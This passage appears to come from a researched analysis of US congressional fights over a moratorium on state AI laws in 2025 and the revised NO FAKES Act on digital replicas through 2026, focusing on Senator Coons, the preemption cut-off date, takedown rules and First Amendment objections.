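The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety, "rights of publicity" and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". The list of examples ended with "a body of common law", followed by a comma and the condition that the law must address AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden".

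The dispute was over which items on the list that condition covered. If it covered only common law, publicity statutes were safe as long as they were generally applicable. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, thought the condition covered every item. It pointed to the comma, and argued that it would make little sense to apply the condition only to common law, the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately. The institute concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably lose their protection, because statutes like the ELVIS Act "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs".

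The institute's reading of the grammar is plausible, but the institute overstated how narrowly the ELVIS Act targets AI. The act also covers recordings by human impersonators and unauthorised photographs. A court would have been reluctant to rule that an exemption for laws protecting a person's "voice" did not cover Tennessee's. The act's clauses on advertising and publication would probably have survived the moratorium. Its clause on tools was at greater risk, because a rule about cloning software mainly burdens the software's makers.

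Singers who relied on common law, as Bette Midler did against Ford, had more reason to worry because the burden test applied to them on either reading. The AFL-CIO, a labour federation, made this point more broadly in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, which collected opponents' statements. The federation called the compromise worse than the original in this respect because companies could use the test to resist old claims for fraud, negligence and invasion of privacy. Songwriters of North America also opposed the deal, arguing that any moratorium would weaken protections for creators.

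The exemption for publicity laws had no cut-off date, so if it had worked as Blackburn intended, Maryland could have passed its own ELVIS Act in 2026 and enforced it against a song that cloned a singer's voice. The NO FAKES Act would preempt a claim under that new law. The compromise might therefore have left states freer to legislate on this subject than Coons's bill would, though only the bill would have given the singer a federal right.

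### The vote of 1 July

The deal collapsed during all-night voting on amendments to the budget bill. Cruz called up the compromise, amendment 2602, and told the Senate that a few hours earlier he and Blackburn had an agreement. He said it had "protected the rights of creative artists", that Trump had called it terrific, and that it would have passed easily. He blamed "outside interests" for its failure, naming China, Democratic politicians and left-wing groups, but did not mention the Republican governors.

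Cruz withdrew the amendment and suggested that senators adopt Blackburn's rival proposal by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Blackburn acknowledged "problems with the language" and said she regretted that they had found no compromise to satisfy governors, state legislators and attorneys general. She then called up amendment 2814, which she had proposed with Cantwell. Its operative text read, "Strike section 40012." EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) also names Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as a sponsor, but the Congressional Record of Blackburn calling up the amendment lists only her and Cantwell.

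In a short speech, Blackburn said the Senate had shown that it could not legislate on emerging technology. She gave the NO FAKES Act as an example of a bill it had failed to pass, and said the states had protected children and entertainers in the meantime. She then asked for a recorded vote; without her request, there might be no official record of Coons's position.

At about 4:30 in the morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Coons voted yes, as did Blackburn and Klobuchar (roll call 363). Cruz, who had been the deal's main author, also voted yes, although he had promoted the moratorium for weeks and had defended the compromise minutes earlier. Once the deal had failed, he saw no point in voting to keep the provision. The margin therefore overstates how many senators opposed a moratorium in principle.

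Thom Tillis, a co-author of the NO FAKES Act, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He did not speak in the exchange before the vote and does not appear to have given a reason. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported his vote alongside his remark that Sunday that his decision not to seek re-election gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit". That remark was about retiring and does not explain his vote.

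The Senate then passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day without the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

### What Coons said that summer

There is no known statement by Coons on the moratorium from May, June or July 2025. He did not speak in the exchange before the vote, and his office's July press releases do not mention the moratorium. He may have addressed it in a letter, floor speech or social media post that attracted little notice.

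On 2 June, while the Senate was preparing its version, Coons's office announced a bill he had introduced with the Republican Chuck Grassley to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. The announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), quoted him as saying that AI could transform the world "for the better and for the worse". He called the bill one of several tools that Congress must enact, but did not discuss what states should do.

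In July, two weeks after the vote, Senator Chris Coons's office published a statement in which he criticized Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China and warned that it would erase America's lead. Supporters of the moratorium had also invoked competition with China, but Coons was discussing exports and did not say in the statement whether state laws hold American companies back.

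Coons also criticised the budget law itself. In a radio interview that his office publicised in late July, he said it would make Americans "hungrier, sicker, and more divided", and spoke of cuts to food aid and health care to pay for tax cuts. The excerpts do not mention AI.

The roll call shows how Coons voted but not why. The amendment struck the whole section, including the $500 million and its conditions, so a senator could have voted yes to defend state AI laws, protect broadband grants, or keep this kind of policy out of a budget bill.

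## The revised NO FAKES Act and the return of preemption, July 2025 to December 2026

In September 2025, ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, Ted Cruz published a plan for federal AI policy and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* reported that he also vowed to revive the ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "not at all dead". His bill had no co-sponsors at that point.

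In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked White House advisers to draft legislation preempting them. An executive order can't displace state statutes the way an act of Congress can, so supporters of preemption still needed a bill. They also needed Democratic votes, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

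Coons's bill became part of the effort to preempt state AI laws in 2026. The White House's legislative framework for AI supported federal protection against digital replicas, according to *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors* (2026), an announcement from the RIAA, the recording industry's trade association. Coons and his co-sponsors introduced a revised NO FAKES Act in May, and by June the White House was offering to support it in exchange for preemption of state AI laws.

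### The White House offer of June 2026

Under the proposed trade, Congress would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, it would pass the NO FAKES Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn sponsors. Stan (2026) reported these terms on 10 June in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, citing Axios. Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

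A spokesperson for her office described a narrower package that would preempt only some AI and child safety laws, depending on their subject, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A general three-year block would probably stop a state like Colorado from enforcing its rules on high-risk AI systems, while a block limited to certain subjects might not. The negotiators had not finished the text, so the effect on Tennessee's ELVIS Act was also unsettled.

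The offer partly met the main objection to the 2025 moratorium, that Congress was taking away state protections without replacing them. It was also consistent with Blackburn's position in May 2025 that federal protections should be enacted before any moratorium. But the federal bills in the package dealt with children and digital replicas. If the block was as broad as Stan described, people relying on state laws about other uses of AI, such as automated decisions on housing or jobs, would have lost those protections for three years, with no federal protection in their place.

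Stan reported that free speech groups objected to the package. Cruz opposed it on practical grounds. That summer, he told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that it had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting.

Cruz later gave his own account of the meeting, which PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz* transcribed. He recalled telling Trump that the bill needed 60 votes and saying, "I don't know of a single Democrat supporting this bill". The website inserted "No Fakes" in brackets to identify the bill, but eight Democrats, including Coons, were sponsoring the NO FAKES Act. The remark makes sense only if Cruz meant the wider package, as Raw Story reported.

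Coons is not known to have responded publicly to the offer or to have commented on Cruz's plan or the executive order. If Cruz, an opponent, was right that no Democrat supported the package, then Coons did not support it either. The offer was awkward for Coons because it gave his bipartisan bill White House backing but tied it to a measure that had failed 99 to 1 in an earlier form.

### S. 4591 and the cut-off date

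Coons introduced the revised bill, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026, and House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8915. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the revised bill was the fourth version in about three years, counting the 2023 draft. By late June the Senate bill had sixteen sponsors, eight from each party.

The preemption clause in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is identical to the one in the 2025 bill, including the cut-off date. The Judiciary Committee later replaced the bill's whole text with a substitute, in which the only change to the clause was from "Act" to "section" in three places.

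| Line of the clause | 2025 bill | S. 4591 as introduced | S. 4591 after committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule against state claims over replicas in expressive works | Rights under "this Act" preempt them | Same | Rights under "this section" preempt them |
| Opening of the savings clause | "nothing in this Act" preempts the claims listed | Same | "nothing in this section" preempts them |
| Claims regarding a digital replica | Kept if in existence on 2 January 2025 | Same | Same |
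| Statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas | Kept, whatever their date | Same | Same |
| Claims over tools that can make replicas | Kept if in existence on 2 January 2025 | Same | Same |

The sponsors' summary in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists "Preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects. This both overstates and understates the bill's preemptive effect. It overstates the effect on future laws because states could still legislate on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, and on replicas in ordinary advertisements.

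It also leaves out laws that states have already passed. The clause counts from 2 January 2025, although most readers would take "future" to mean after Congress acts. If a state had given singers a new claim over cloned songs in March 2025, S. 4591 would have displaced that law, even though it was more than a year old when Coons introduced the bill. The act would take effect 180 days after enactment, so if Trump had signed it in December 2026, it would have displaced claims that people had been able to use for up to two years and five months. Its provision on retroactive effect deals only with the new federal right, so it is unclear what would happen to a state lawsuit already under way.

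The gap grows each time the sponsors reintroduce the bill with the same cutoff date, 2 January 2025, which was more than sixteen months past by the time of S. 4591. They have not explained why they kept it. A later date would have spared more state laws and might have upset the studios, which wanted as few of those laws as possible. The bill preempts most state claims created since that date over replicas in expressive works.

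The committee's change from "this Act" to "this section" would make no difference if the bill passed alone, since all of its substance is in one section. It could matter if Congress put the bill into a larger package like the one Blackburn was negotiating. Under the old wording, "nothing in this Act" could have protected older state replica laws from every preemption provision in the package. The new wording limits only the NO FAKES section, so a separate three-year block on state AI laws could reach Tennessee's ELVIS Act unless the block had its own exemption. The drafters may only have been cleaning up the language, as they made the same edit to the effective date.

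### Takedowns, libraries and streaming

The largest change in S. 4591 concerns people whose videos or songs a platform has removed. Under the 2025 text, a platform could safely restore the material only if the uploader sued the complainant within 14 days. The 2026 bill lets the uploader send a counter-notice instead. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues.

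The requirements for a counter-notice are still demanding. The uploader must sign it by hand in front of a notary, declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, briefly explain any exclusion they rely on, such as parody, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even if the uploader does all this, the platform doesn't have to restore the material.

The bill now also requires people who send takedown notices to state a good-faith belief that none of the exclusions applies. A sender who fails to consider the exclusions in good faith is treated as having knowingly misrepresented the facts and owes at least $25,000 per notice to whoever was harmed.

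The research exemption covers nonprofit libraries and archives that are open to the public or to outside researchers, and accredited nonprofit educational institutions acting without a commercial purpose. The sponsors describe it as an exemption for "libraries, archives, and research institutions", which is a little broader than the text. A university would qualify, but the bill as introduced does not list independent laboratories that study deepfakes.

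S. 4591 treats songs that users upload to streaming services differently from the rest of the catalogue. The notice-and-takedown rules apply to user uploads. A service is liable for other songs only if it knows that a replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoids finding out. The bill also expressly covers companies that supply recordings to streaming services, so a distributor that knowingly delivered a song in a cloned voice could be liable. The Digital Media Association welcomed the changes but said there were still issues to resolve, and Spotify took much the same view.

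At the hearing in May 2025, Coons asked how to persuade Meta and TikTok to support the bill. TikTok and OpenAI endorsed the 2026 version, but Meta was not on the sponsors' list of supporters.

### The committee vote of 18 June

Coons offered the committee substitute for himself and Blackburn, and the committee adopted it without objection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The substitute protects people from liability if a replica's resemblance to a real person is "purely coincidental" and that person is not publicly recognised or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. A disclaimer does not count as evidence of coincidence. For example, someone who invents a synthetic narrator and later learns that it sounds like a schoolteacher in Ohio would have a defence.

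The substitute also excludes characters that players customise inside video games from the definition of user uploads. Roll Call reported that the substitute sets out how heirs can register rights for people who died in the ten years before enactment. This procedure would not help the estate of Elvis Presley, who died in 1977.

The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, with no senator recorded against it. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes Coons as saying that everyone deserved to own their voice and likeness, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". He hoped the full Senate would pass the bill soon. Roll Call reported that he called the bill a "real compromise" at the meeting.

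Neither remark concerned state law, nor did his statement introducing the bill in May. Blackburn did raise the subject, telling the committee that "America needs one set of rules for AI" and that the NO FAKES Act was a critical part of them.

The vote was unanimous, but the Republicans Cruz, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri expressed concerns, as did the California Democrat Alex Padilla. Lee warned that the bill might chill free speech. Padilla thought the new version was much improved but wanted more work on the duties it placed on streaming services, game developers and platforms of different sizes. These senators let the bill leave the committee on the understanding that work on it would continue, so Cruz's later objection was less of a reversal than it looked.

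### Cruz's objections and the First Amendment

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote but which any one senator can block. Cruz blocked it on the floor. He said the bill was not ready, and he questioned whether it might cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares on social media. He told Blackburn he was "happy to work with" her but objected "at least as of now."

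Coons answered that the bill had been through every stage the Senate could require, including hearings, technical review and committee votes. He called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story. That was a fair answer to a complaint about process, but it did not show that the bill avoided restricting too much speech. Cruz blocked a second request on 17 November.

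The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also opposes the bill on First Amendment grounds. The sponsors reply mainly by pointing to the exclusions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. Blackburn told the Senate that the bill did not threaten free speech and described it as a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. The point about scams does little to answer the objection, because critics were not defending scams and the bill also covers many replicas that deceive no one. A defendant cannot rely on a label disclosing that AI made the replica.

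The bill's exclusions are a better answer, because they cover replicas used "consistent with the public interest" in genuine satire or parody. The Onion would have a strong defence if it published a fake video of a senator as an obvious joke. Trump's posts are harder to generalise about. An absurd video of a political opponent is probably satire, but a realistic one in which the opponent calmly announces a policy they never held is much harder to defend, and is close to what the bill is meant to stop. A court could also decide that a particular joke isn't "consistent with the public interest".

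But a platform must first decide whether the exclusions apply. Suppose a politician complains about a realistic parody. If the platform removes it, the bill protects the platform from liability. If the platform leaves it up and a court later decides that it was not parody, the platform owes at least $25,000, even if it made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. The bill sets a lower limit for platforms that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica at all, but a realistic parody is still a replica. The platform therefore risks liability if it misjudges the parody, and it gains very little by leaving the video up.

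After the committee vote, NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the bill gave platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful material and that the counter-notice system was unworkable. That description is too strong for a large film studio, which can easily find a notary, but more accurate for a teenager with a parody account or anyone joking about an election ten days away, since the platform must wait at least 14 days before restoring the video. The penalty for careless complaints should deter some bad notices, though it may be hard to prove that a sender never considered whether a video was satire.

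Cruz and FIRE therefore have a good argument about the takedown system and a weaker one about what the bill prohibits. The sponsors could reduce the problem without giving up the new federal right, for example by extending the lower cap on damages to platforms that reasonably believe an exclusion applies. The recording industry would probably resist that change because more unauthorised replicas would stay online during disputes.

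NetChoice also complained that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". Jennifer Rothman had made a similar complaint about the earlier versions.

### The end of the Congress

By early December 2026 the Senate had not passed S. 4591. The bill was still on the Senate's calendar, so the sponsors could ask for unanimous consent again, seek time for a full debate and vote, or try to attach it to a larger bill. Cruz could block a unanimous consent request by himself, but not the other two options.

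The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. The June committee vote would not carry over, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill under a new number and take it back through the Judiciary Committee.

The group of senators who wrote the NO FAKES Act is breaking up. Tillis did not seek re-election and leaves the Senate in January. Blackburn and Klobuchar have terms until 2031, but both entered their states' 2026 races for governor, and a governor cannot also serve in the Senate. Coons won another six-year term in November. If he reintroduces the bill with the same cut-off date, which will by then be more than two years past, it will displace state claims created since that date.
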